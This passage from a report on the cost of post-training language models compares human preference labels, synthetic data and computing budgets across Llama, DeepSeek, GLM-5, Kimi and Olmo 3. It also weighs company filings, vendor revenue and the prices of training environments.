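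### From human judgements to generated examples

According to Lambert in Interconnects, Meta bought 1.4 million preference pairs for Llama 2 in 2023 and a similar number for Llama 3.1 in 2024, by which time about 200 people worked on post-training. If each Llama 2 pair was a separate judgement, Meta's raters completed about 42 times as many rating tasks as OpenAI's did for InstructGPT. Lambert guesses that Llama 2 cost 10 to 20 million dollars in total.

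A developer may have to pay for such labels more than once. Ouyang and colleagues note that a developer can repeat the RLHF cycle, and each round needs new judgements of the latest assistant's answers.

The research institute Ai2 bought no human data for Tülu 3, but it still had to pay for staff and for the computing needed to generate, filter and check text. Lambert, who worked on the project, estimates that it cost more than a million dollars.

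DeepSeek has published much more about its generated data than about its human data. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), it assembled 85,267 tasks to train the model as an agent that uses tools such as a search engine or a code editor over many steps. It generated the prompts for 54,692 of these tasks, extracted the other 30,575 from internet sources, and took none from conversations with users.

For one group of tasks, DeepSeek generated the environments as well as the prompts. An AI agent received a task category, such as planning a trip, and gathered relevant data into a database. It then wrote the tools needed for the task, along with a simple problem, a solution and a program to check answers. If the solution failed the check, the agent revised the solution or the checker. Once the solution passed, the agent made the problem harder and repeated the process.

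In one example, a traveller wants a three-day itinerary from Hangzhou in which the price of the second night's hotel determines how much is left for restaurants and sightseeing. A plan that meets every condition is hard to find but easy to check. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. On a sample of 50, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an earlier version, still succeeded only 12% of the time, and the best closed model that DeepSeek tried succeeded 62% of the time.

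DeepSeek gives no comparable numbers for human work. Its model card for V3.2 (DeepSeek, 2026) says that its research team produces question-and-answer pairs "manually or automatically", and that a small portion may draw on users' input. The card doesn't give the total number of pairs or the number written by people.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company no longer trains a separate reward model to produce a single score. Instead, the assistant uses written criteria to judge answers to tasks that no program can check, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. DeepSeek reports that this works with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations" but doesn't say how many.

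### Other reports from 2026

Some developers count their examples in detail without separating human from machine work. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that works in English and Korean and can answer either directly or after reasoning. It lists 2.91 million demonstrations for direct answers and 4.60 million for reasoning. The total of about 7.5 million is roughly 590 times as many as OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The report breaks the demonstrations down by language and subject, not by whether a person or a model wrote them. People are unlikely to have written more than a small part of them, but the breakdown doesn't confirm this.

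Ordinary conversation falls under a category called "general", which makes up 31% of the demonstrations for direct answers but only 2% of those for reasoning, which are mostly about science, general knowledge, mathematics and code. The total number of examples is therefore a poor guide to how much a developer has invested in conversation.

Z.ai, another Chinese company, still uses people in several roles. For *GLM-5* (2026), it developed some of its mathematics and science problems with unnamed outside annotation vendors. It kept problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. People also helped filter its role-playing data. For programming, an automated process used real software projects to build more than 10,000 environments in which tests could check the model's work.

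Z.ai added answers written by human experts to the final stage of reinforcement learning, which covers general conversation. It had noticed that a model trained only on model outputs drifts towards a recognizable style, often wordy and formulaic, and the expert answers gave the model a different style to aim for. Z.ai gives exact technical settings, such as the 32 answers the model generates for each reasoning problem, but does not say how many experts took part or how many answers they wrote.

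Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, built the post-training of *Kimi K2* (2025) around a large supply of synthesized examples of tool use. With *Kimi K2.5* (2026), it found that adding human-designed visual examples during instruction tuning made the model generalize worse. This is compatible with Z.ai's finding, which concerned prose style rather than tasks involving images. Human examples seem to help when the aim is to write like a person, but may hold a model back when it can find better methods by itself.

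By 2026, post-training could involve a very large number of practice environments. Moonshot trained *Kimi K3* (2026), a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, with reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. Third-party notes on *Kimi K3* describe nine specialist models that Moonshot then distilled into one. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the agentic training ran inside 51 million sandboxes, small isolated virtual computers in which a model can run programs without affecting anything outside.

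### Reported computing

DeepSeek reported one of the smallest figures for post-training computing for a major model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2,664,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips for pre-training, 119,000 for extending the length of text V3 could handle, and 5,000 for post-training, which is 0.19% of the pre-training hours. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips could have finished post-training in under two and a half hours. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the three stages cost $5.576 million in total, of which post-training accounts for $10,000.

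A year later, the company put the post-training budget for V3.2 at more than 10% of its pre-training budget. It argued that open models had fallen behind closed ones partly because their developers used too little computing for post-training, and reported that performance kept improving as it extended reinforcement learning.

The increase is large, but its size depends on what DeepSeek counted. DeepSeek applies the 10% to all post-training in one passage and to reinforcement learning alone in another, and it doesn't specify which pre-training it means. Ten percent of V3's pre-training would be 266,400 GPU-hours, more than 50 times what V3's post-training took. But V3.2 started from an existing model, which DeepSeek trained further on about 946 billion tokens. At V3's rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, that would take about 170,000 GPU-hours, and 10% of it would be only 17,000.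 The first reading is more natural, but even on the second, V3.2's post-training took more than three times as many GPU-hours as V3's did.

Post-training's share of total computing had already begun to rise elsewhere. Early in 2025, Lambert estimated it at 40% or more for some reasoning models in the style of OpenAI's o1.

A modest project can also report a high share of computing for post-training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a model for the languages of India, records about 17,205 GPU-hours of instruction tuning and 763 of reinforcement learning on Nvidia's H200 chips. Together they make up about a third of the hours in its table. Most of the rest went to continued pre-training of an existing base model, and the table leaves out the computing that produced that base model. Including it would make the post-training share much smaller. The project also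 used over 22 times as much computing for instruction tuning as for reinforcement learning, the reverse of the usual pattern in large reasoning models.

The next table collects these figures. "Undisclosed" means that the developer describes using something but does not give the amount. A dash means that the sources cited here contain no figure.

| Model | Human labels | Synthetic examples | Post-training computing |
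|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 12,725 demonstrations; rankings for 33,207 prompts | None mentioned | 4.9 petaflop/s-days for instruction tuning; 60 for PPO |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 1.4 million preference pairs | — | — |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | Similar to Llama 2 | — | — |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | None bought | — | 11,776 GPU-hours for the largest reinforcement learning run |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | — | Reasoning distilled from R1; — | 5,000 GPU-hours |
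| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Undisclosed | 54,692 generated agent prompts | Over 10% of pre-training; hours undisclosed |
| A.X K1 (2026) | — | 7.51 million demonstrations, not divided by author | — |
| GLM-5 (2026) | Undisclosed | Over 10,000 coding environments, among others | Undisclosed |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | "Minimal"; number undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Indic-first model (2026) | — | — | 17,205 GPU-hours for instruction tuning; 763 for reinforcement learning |

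The figures within a column of this table can't be added together because their units aren't equivalent. A preference pair takes less work to produce than a demonstration, and one coding environment may support thousands of attempts. An hour on an H200 also provides more computation than an hour on an older chip.

### What the reports leave out

Failed and preliminary runs are the most obvious omission. The Indic-first model's developers are unusually explicit that their GPU-hours cover only the versions that led directly to the release. They exclude tests, discarded runs, retries, experimental branches and ablations (experiments that change one ingredient to measure its effect), as well as the computing for translation. The 763 hours of reinforcement learning cover a single production run of 40 steps. Extra runs are a normal part of post-training. The Olmo 3 team, for instance, ran each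 stage several times to find good settings.

Another omission is the cost of other models that contributed to the result. DeepSeek-V3 learned to reason from examples produced by the company's R1 models, but its table of costs has no entry for training those models. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in six areas, including mathematics, programming and search, as well as models for writing and general questions. It used large-scale reinforcement learning on each, then used them to generate examples for the final model. DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teacher models. A figure for the last run alone would leave out all of this work, which accounts for much of what the finished assistant can do.

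Generating data also uses computing that isn't counted as training. To produce search questions for V3.2, DeepSeek had one agent explore a subject and write a question with its answer. Several other agents, in different configurations, tried to answer it, and another checked all the answers in multiple passes. DeepSeek kept the question only if the original answer was correct and every other answer was wrong. Each rejected question still used computing for all these agents. Z.ai selected problems that GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro could solve, so it depended on models that other companies had paid to train.

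Agents also need sandboxes, which use processors and storage that GPU-hours don't measure. DeepSeek's platform runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. Interruptions also waste chip time. On DeepSeek's cluster, a more urgent job can interrupt any other, and hardware often fails, so the company records every generated token in order to resume interrupted answers. Developers differ in whether they count this lost time. The developers of the Indic-first model note that one of their pre-training entries includes startup and recovery time, which suggests that other entries do not.

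The computing figures exclude salaries. Lambert based his estimates for the Llama models mainly on staff and data costs, then added computing. Vendors' bills are also hard to find. OpenAI named its suppliers but did not say what it paid them, and Z.ai did not name its vendors. Without prices or hours worked, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has replaced human labour or only stopped describing it.

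For anyone interested in conversation, undisclosed rating instructions may matter more than an undisclosed price. Z.ai rewarded GLM-5 for "emotional intelligence", which it describes as being empathetic, insightful and close to natural human communication. Somebody had to decide what counts as empathy when a user is upset, and whether an empathetic answer should contradict a user who is wrong. InstructGPT's hedging shows that a single line of guidance can have a large effect. If developers published their instructions, outsiders could judge whether an assistant's habit is an accident of training or something raters were told to reward.

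A very small post-training figure can be accurate and still mislead. DeepSeek's $10,000 is what it would cost to rent the chips for V3's post-training if a developer already had the base model, the data, the teacher model and the right settings. A developer starting without them would have to spend much more.

An invented example with a pipeline like that of DeepSeek-V4 shows how far apart the two can be. A developer trains ten specialists for 5,000 GPU-hours each and merges them in a run of another 5,000, and every step takes three attempts. The computing comes to

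$$(10 + 1) \times 3 \times 5{,}000 = 165{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours},$$

or $330,000 at $2 an hour. Twenty staff at $100,000 each add $2 million, and 100,000 human labels at $5 each add $500,000, for a total of $2.83 million. If the developer publishes the GPU-hours of the successful merger and nothing else, readers will calculate a cost of $10,000, about 0.35% of what it spent.

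## A measured account of one open project, Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is a family of openly released language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), with 7 or 32 billion parameters. Each size comes in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out its reasoning first. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts the computing behind the whole project, including the trials and failures that other developers leave out. The project used 8.34 million H100 GPU-hours, of which 1.49 million went to the runs that produced the released models and 6.85 million, or 82.2%, to development.

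Morrison and Smith also worked on Olmo 3, so they are reporting on their own project, but they had access to records that outsiders never see.

### How they measured energy

The method comes from *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* by Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), who logged the power draw of one server's GPUs several times a second during each run and extrapolated to the other servers. For Olmo 3, the researchers multiplied GPU power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the computing equipment, then by 1.2 to cover cooling and other building overheads.

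Epoch AI derived the factor of 1.74 from specifications for Nvidia's newer GB200 systems at peak load, but Olmo 3 ran on H100s, and not always at peak load. A fixed multiplier also assumes that the rest of a server uses less power whenever its GPUs do, so it probably understates the energy used while GPUs wait for work. The GPU-hour figures are more reliable because they don't depend on these assumptions.

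### Where the hours went

The table converts GPU-hours to dollars at $2 each, the price the Olmo team used. Mid-training is extra training on selected data between pre-training and post-training.

| Stage | Final runs, GPU-hours | Development, GPU-hours | Development share | All runs at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1,284,762 | 2,789,689 | 68.5% | $8.15 million |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62,183 | 2,418,870 | 97.5% | $4.96 million |
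| Instruction tuning | 21,293 | 278,342 | 92.9% | $0.60 million |
| DPO | 1,947 | 65,322 | 97.1% | $0.13 million |
| Reinforcement learning, updates | 35,605 | 467,444 | 92.9% | $1.01 million |
| Reinforcement learning, rollouts | 79,537 | 830,044 | 91.3% | $1.82 million |
| Total | 1,485,329 | 6,849,711 | 82.2% | $16.67 million |

Post-training took 1.78 million GPU-hours, 21% of the total, and 92% of those hours went to development. In total, pre-training used about 3 times as much compute as its final runs, and post-training used about 13 times as much.

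In DPO, an extreme case, the final runs used 1,947 of the 67,269 GPU-hours, or about one in 35. A single run is short, so a team can do many, and *Olmo 3* explains why this team needed to. More preference pairs did not always give a better model, so the team also had to search for the right number. Adding more programming prompts lowered the scores on programming tests. The team ended up comparing nine hand-made mixtures of prompts with a random one. Even so, all the work on DPO took less than 1% of the project's GPU-hours.

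The search for a learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters, shows how quickly trials add up. For instruction tuning of the 32B Think model, Ai2 tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours:

$$4 \times 256 \times 36 = 36{,}864 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

At $2 an hour, that is $73,728. The team then spent about 12 hours evaluating and merging the results. The released model is a weighted average of two models trained at different learning rates, so about half of the search counts as final runs and the rest as development. The search also came late, after the team had worked out the recipe on smaller models. The search accounts for only about 12% of the GPU-hours spent on instruction tuning.

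While developing the 7B recipe, the team used 10–20% of its computing budget for evaluation, partly because reasoning models generate long answers.

Development took a smaller share of GPU-hours in Ai2's earlier projects. In 2025, Morrison and colleagues counted 680,000 GPU-hours of development out of 1.65 million, or 41%, though the later audit puts the share at about 50%. The audit attributes the increase to the longer pipeline, in which each added stage needs its own experiments. The added stages can explain only part of the increase, because development made up 68.5% of Olmo 3's pre-training alone.

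### Instruct and Think

The final post-training runs for the 32B Instruct model took 7,128 GPU-hours: 647 for instruction tuning, 775 for DPO and 5,706 for reinforcement learning. The 32B Think model took 96,561, all but 661 of them for reinforcement learning. Think used 13.5 times as many GPU-hours as Instruct and 17 times as much energy (98,464 kilowatt-hours against 5,659). The energy gap is wider because a larger share of Think's GPU-hours went to generating rollouts, and GPUs generating text draw much more power than GPUs waiting for it.

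Generation accounts for 87% of the energy in Think's post-training, so the factor of 17 depends heavily on how much power the generating chips drew. Morrison and colleagues put this at about 600 watts per chip. Their energy figures for generation equal the GPU-hours multiplied by exactly 600 watts and the overheads, so they are estimates rather than meter readings for each run.

These figures also leave out a stage that the two versions share. Before they branched, the 32B model was instruction-tuned on examples of written-out reasoning, which took 18,070 GPU-hours. With that stage included, Instruct took 25,198 GPU-hours and Think took 114,631, so Think used 4.5 times the GPU-hours and about four times the energy. The factor of 17 is the right ratio for a developer building both versions, because it compares only what each one adds. A developer who wants just one version and follows Ai2's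 recipe has to run the shared stage as well, so the smaller ratios apply.

An Instruct model can be trained without the shared stage, but it performs somewhat worse. In a test on an intermediate 7B version, training first on the reasoning examples raised the average score from 44.5 to 47.8, with gains in mathematics, science and programming. The AlpacaEval score rose only from 27.0 to 27.1. In that benchmark, a judge model compares answers to single requests with those of a reference model.

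The cost of Think also depends on when the developer stops training. Ai2 released a first 32B Think model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, which took about five days. It then continued the run for 21 more days on 224 GPUs, or 112,896 GPU-hours, and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. That figure doesn't exactly match the audit, which gives 95,900 GPU-hours for Think's reinforcement learning. Ai2 stopped at 2,300 steps because it had run out of compute, although scores were still rising.

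They weren't rising for chat. The longer run lifted the score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 47.6 to 68.1. On AlpacaEval, the model fell from 74.2 to 69.1, exactly where it had been after instruction tuning. The 32B Instruct model followed a similar course:

| 32B Instruct after | GPU-hours for the stage | AlpacaEval | AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
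| Instruction tuning | 647 | 42.2 | 8.2 |
| DPO | 775 | 69.7 | 23.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5,706 | 59.8 | 57.9 |

The final DPO run, which used about $1,550 of computing, gave the largest gain in chat. Reinforcement learning cost seven times as much, more than doubled the mathematics score and lost about a third of what DPO had gained on AlpacaEval. The $1,550 somewhat understates DPO's cost, since it excludes the search for its settings and the answers that other models wrote for it. AlpacaEval is also limited to a model's judgment of single answers. But on this evidence, most of the money spent on reinforcement learning went into abilities other than conversation.

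### Why the training chips waited

For the 32B Think model, Ai2 used 20 servers with eight GPUs each to generate rollouts and eight such servers to update the model. The rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens and could run to 32,768. Generating them one token at a time took much longer than updating the model. In one typical run, the update took only 125 of the roughly 1,000 seconds in each step. Across the project, the training GPUs were idle about 75% of the time while rollouts were being generated, and each drew 130–220 watts while idle.

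Ai2 could not move the idle chips to generation because it needed their memory. It had spread the model over as few training chips as would hold it, and had not tried to speed them up. The team suspects that a better arrangement exists. Adding more chips for generation doesn't fully solve the problem, since a few very long answers can hold up a whole batch.

Several software changes reduced the waste. If a batch is generated in the simplest way, a chip that finishes a short answer waits for the longest one, which would have wasted up to 54% of the generating capacity. Ai2 instead started a new answer as soon as an old one ended, and sent updated parameters to the generating chips without waiting for them to finish their answers. In a benchmark, these and other improvements raised generation speed from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second. When the team repeated a training run for the 7B Think model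 on the new system, it took six days instead of about 15. The audit doesn't include the pay of the engineers who made these improvements.

### The bill in dollars

In the *Olmo 3* report, Ai2 puts the cost of the first 32B Think model at $2.75 million, based on renting 1,024 GPUs for 56 days at $2 per GPU-hour. Post-training took about nine of those days. The figure is more complete than most because it includes crashes, evaluation and waiting as well as successful runs, but it excludes the cost of developing the training recipe.

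At $2 an hour, the audit's 8.34 million GPU-hours, which cover all the models and the research behind them, would cost $16.7 million. At $2.74, the price EconoTimes reported for actual transactions in October 2026, they would cost $22.8 million. Post-training accounts for $3.6 million of the total at the lower price and $4.9 million at the higher one. The final post-training runs for all four models would cost only $277,000 at $2 an hour, including $193,000 for the 32B Think model and $14,000 for the 32B Instruct model.

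### Data generation, energy, carbon and water

These sums exclude the computing used to generate much of the training data. Ai2 used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer with AMD MI250X chips, to generate examples for instruction tuning and DPO and to remove reinforcement learning problems that the model solved too often.

These hours shouldn't be added to the H100-hours. Each MI250X contains two processors, which Morrison and colleagues count separately, so each MI250X hour they report is an hour on half a chip. That half-chip runs at a different speed from an H100 and, by their estimate, draws 200 watts, compared with the H100's 600. The total of 13.2 million GPU-hours in their summary table combines both kinds of hours, so it has no clear meaning. An H100's rental price doesn't apply to Frontier's hours either.

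Measured by energy, data generation accounted for about 2 of the project's 12.3 gigawatt-hours, or a sixth. All of it served post-training, so post-training's 21% share of the H100-hours understates its share of the whole project. The energy estimate is rough because it applies the overheads and electricity mix of Ai2's cluster in Texas to a machine in Tennessee.

The whole project emitted an estimated 4,251 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, including 172 tonnes from manufacturing the hardware. The total equals the emissions from a year's electricity for 847 American homes. The project also consumed 15.9 million litres of water, about what the average American uses in 140 years. Almost all the water evaporated at power stations, because the Texas data center recirculates its cooling water. The same training in a building with evaporative cooling could have used much more.

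Olmo 3's carbon emissions were more than eight times the 493 tonnes reported for Ai2's earlier models, but the two estimates used different methods. The 2025 estimate for the earlier models counted only the GPUs and the building's overheads, while Olmo 3's also includes a factor of 1.74 for other equipment. Without that factor, Olmo 3's emissions from electricity would be about five times those of the earlier models.

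### How far the figures apply to commercial assistants

Development probably also takes a large share of computing at commercial companies. Final runs took 17.8% of Olmo 3's GPU-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of research computing spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Rollouts are also likely to take most of the computing in reinforcement learning for commercial assistants, especially those that use tools over many steps.

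The dollar amounts carry over much less well, because Olmo 3 got most of its data without paying people to write it. The prompts came largely from public collections, including real users' conversations with chatbots. Models from other developers, such as QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1, wrote many of the answers, and the audit doesn't include the cost of training those models.

Ai2 produced many of its preference pairs without a judge, by taking one answer from Qwen3 32B and one from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B and labelling the larger model's answer as better. In all, 259,922 preference pairs were available for the Instruct models. Having people label them all would have cost between $1.3 million and $5.2 million, at Interconnects' estimate of $5 to $20 per label. All the H100 computing for post-training, including failed runs, cost $3.6 million at $2 an hour. For a company that still relies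 on raters, the audit could therefore omit a labelling bill as large as all the post-training costs it covers.

Only 10,000 of the Instruct preference pairs, under 4%, came from a set built for conversations of several turns. Ai2 made these conversations by having models write follow-up requests or by putting related questions before the original one. The two conversations in each pair differed only in the last turn. To choose between finished candidates, staff also tested them on their own questions and looked for faults the benchmarks had missed. To train and test on long exchanges with real people, a company would have to pay for far more human time, and Olmo 3's accounts give no basis for estimating how much.

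## Company filings and market estimates of the bill

Developers record post-training payments as expenses, and when the money goes to an outside cloud company or data vendor, the supplier records it as revenue. An analyst can estimate the cost from either set of accounts, but the share spent on post-training is hard to separate from the totals because a developer's computing bill covers many models and a vendor's revenue comes from many customers.

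### Research computing and final runs

Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their filings had to show what they spent on computing for research and development. MiniMax had spent $141 million in the year to September 2025 and Z.ai $216 million in the year to June 2025. Denain and Wu compared these sums with the estimated cost of the final runs for models released about a quarter later, since a company pays for a model months before its release. They converted arithmetic into dollars with the formula

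$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP/s} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's top speed that the run achieves. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations on H800 chips, at 25% utilization and $2 an hour, takes about 1.12 million GPU-hours and costs $2.25 million. Denain and Wu let utilization vary from 15% to 35% and the price from $1.50 to $3.00, which gives a cost of $1.2 million to $5.6 million for the same run.

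Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of research computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% in Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu say the error bars on all three are wide. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is somewhat too low because the total still includes MiniMax's research spending on Hailuo.

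The OpenAI figure has a weaker basis than the other two. Epoch AI relied on press reports about investor documents from September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion, for a total of $5 billion. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share 8%. The cost of the final runs is also uncertain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days. Combining all the lowest assumptions gives $130 million and all the highest $1.2 billion, though neither extreme is likely.

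These shares combine pre-training and post-training, and the estimates are least certain for post-training. For OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of the base model's computing. Denain and Wu put chip utilization during reinforcement learning at 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix. At $2 per chip-hour, 10<sup>24</sup> operations of reinforcement learning would cost $2.8–11 million with the first range and $5.6–56 million with the second. The filings don't give the cost of post-training, but they are good evidence that final runs take a minority of research computing. The same was true of Olmo 3, where development took 82.2% of the GPU-hours.

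Using year-end projections from press reports, Epoch AI put Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models and $2.7 billion for running them for customers. If the training figure is all computing, as Epoch AI assumes, the remaining $2.9 billion is an upper limit on spending on people and data, since it also covers everything else.

Anthropic gave a firmer total on October 26, 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration for its planned share sale. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That half-year expense was more than the $6.8 billion estimated for all of 2025. But the combined figure doesn't by itself show how much went to post-training,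 pre-training or serving customers.

### Labelling revenue against computing

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the total estimated 2024 revenue of data-labelling companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox with the total computing cost of six leading models of that year: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. The labelling revenue was about 3.1 times the computing cost.

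The revenue sum covers much more work than the computing sum. It includes everything the vendors sold, to any customer and for any model, released or not. Google and the Pentagon, for example, are customers of large American data vendors, according to People's Daily Online's *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026), but none of the six models is theirs. The computing sum includes only the "marginal" cost, by which Zhu and Kang mean the cost of the final training run, excluding earlier experiments and data center construction.

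If final runs make up between 9.6% and 22.6% of research computing, as Denain and Wu's figures suggest, counting all of that computing lowers the ratio of labelling to computing costs from 3.1 to roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Labelling would still be a large expense, but smaller than computing.

Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They warn that much of the growth comes from Mercor, whose annualized revenue rose from $1 million to $100 million. An 88-fold rise is hard to believe for the whole market. Scale alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024. Even if the whole market was worth $3 billion that year, 88-fold growth would mean it was worth only $34 million in 2023. The figure looks more like an average of individual companies' growth rates, in which a small newcomer counts as much as an established vendor.

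Zhu and Kang's example of a single model, MiniMax-M1, avoids the mismatch between markets and models but depends on an assumed price. MiniMax spent about $500,000 on computing to train M1 with reinforcement learning on some 140,000 examples. It didn't disclose what the examples cost. Zhu and Kang assumed that a person had labelled each one for $100, which gives $14 million, or 28 times the computing cost. They acknowledge that the examples might instead have come from another model.

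| Assumed price per example | Cost of 140,000 examples | Multiple of computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $1,400 | 0.003 |
| $3.57 | $500,000 | 1 |
| $20 | $2.8 million | 5.6 |
| $100 (Zhu and Kang) | $14 million | 28 |

Zhu and Kang's conclusion that data costs more than computing holds only if each example costs more than $3.57. They assume a price of $100 and point out that data would still cost about three times as much as computing if that price were ten times too high. That is a fair defence if people labelled the examples, but a label from a model can cost less than one cent. They use the same $100 for their other example, SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries. At that price, its 600 annotations would have cost $60,000, compared with $360 for computing.

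### Lambert's estimates for Llama

Lambert's estimates in Interconnects cover post-training alone, which makes them more useful here than the company totals. Lambert guesses that post-training cost well under $1 million for Meta's first LLaMA, which received only instruction tuning, $10–20 million for Llama 2, and more than $50 million, possibly much more, for Llama 3.1.

At Lambert's own prices of $5 to $20 per human preference label, Llama 2's 1.4 million pairs would have cost $7 million to $28 million. The upper figure is more than the estimate for all of Llama 2's post-training, so if that estimate is right, Meta paid less than about $14 per pair. Labels from a model, at less than a cent each, would have cost under $14,000.

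Salaries alone could account for the $50 million minimum for Llama 3.1. A team of 200 people would cost that much a year at $250,000 each, before Meta spends anything on labels or chips. Cheaper labels would therefore reduce only part of the bill.

### What vendors earn now

Vendors' sales have grown a great deal since 2024. Scale expected revenue of $2 billion in 2025, more than double its 2024 revenue, according to a Bloomberg report that Zhu and Kang quote. In *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, Hovde (2025) estimated that each leading AI developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation.

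The most detailed recent figures are for Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors and other specialists to write and judge training data. The Information obtained the financial document containing these figures, and 茄子 (2026) summarized it in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it, or $559 million, came from companies that build foundation models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, so a developer's bill is about one and a half times what the workers receive.

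Mercor's "annualized" revenue of $2 billion in June is that month's sales multiplied by twelve, whereas sales for the whole first half work out to about $1.2 billion a year. Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion. That valuation reflects what investors expect Mercor to earn, not spending on data.

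Demand can also fall quickly. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security incident in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. Palazzolo notes in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that vendors' customers have occasionally cut their spending. Mercor expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells more to other businesses. That would make vendor revenue an even poorer measure of what it costs to build a general assistant.

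### Training environments

AI developers now spend part of the money on reinforcement learning environments, simulated workplaces in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the result. Barber and Denain, who gathered information from 18 people at environment startups and AI developers, report that contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. A single task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and rarely as much as $20,000. Purchases with exclusive rights cost four to five times as much.

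The simulated software is a separate expense. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to develop ChatGPT Agent. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Developers reuse these copies for later models, so the data cost of any one model depends on whether an accountant charges the whole purchase to the first model or divides it among all of them.

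The computing used to train a model on a task can cost more than the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens. The computing would cost $480 per training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five runs. At the usual task prices, the task would cost 8% to 83% as much as the computing, the opposite of Zhu and Kang's result. But Mechanize has a commercial reason to favour expensive tasks, and its result depends on the price of tokens. At $3 per million, the computing for five runs would cost $480, which is within the price range of the tasks.

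Computing also appears to cost more than environments in company totals. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with about $19 billion of projected research computing at OpenAI in 2026 and conclude that spending on computing will far exceed spending on environments, even allowing for Anthropic's smaller size. Vendor sales understate spending on environments, though, because developers build some themselves to keep their plans secret and avoid a vendor's margin.

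Little of this money appears to go into ordinary conversation. Coding remains a major source of demand, and Barber and Denain's interviewees expected the most growth in office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Some also mentioned growing interest in training for multi-turn exchanges with users, but gave no spending figures.

### Chinese developers as customers

Chinese developers also buy from American vendors, but the best-known estimate of their spending is poorly sourced. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese AI developers together spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, an average of $83 million each. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The estimate covers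 data labelling in general, with no separate amount for environments.

The evidence that vendors sold environments to Chinese developers is better than the evidence of how large those sales were. The newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine vendors to work for Chinese developers and described data indicating that Mercor sold programming environments to Alibaba. SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai. The evidence is stronger for some companies than for others, and ChinaTalk's list doesn't establish that all nine sold environments.

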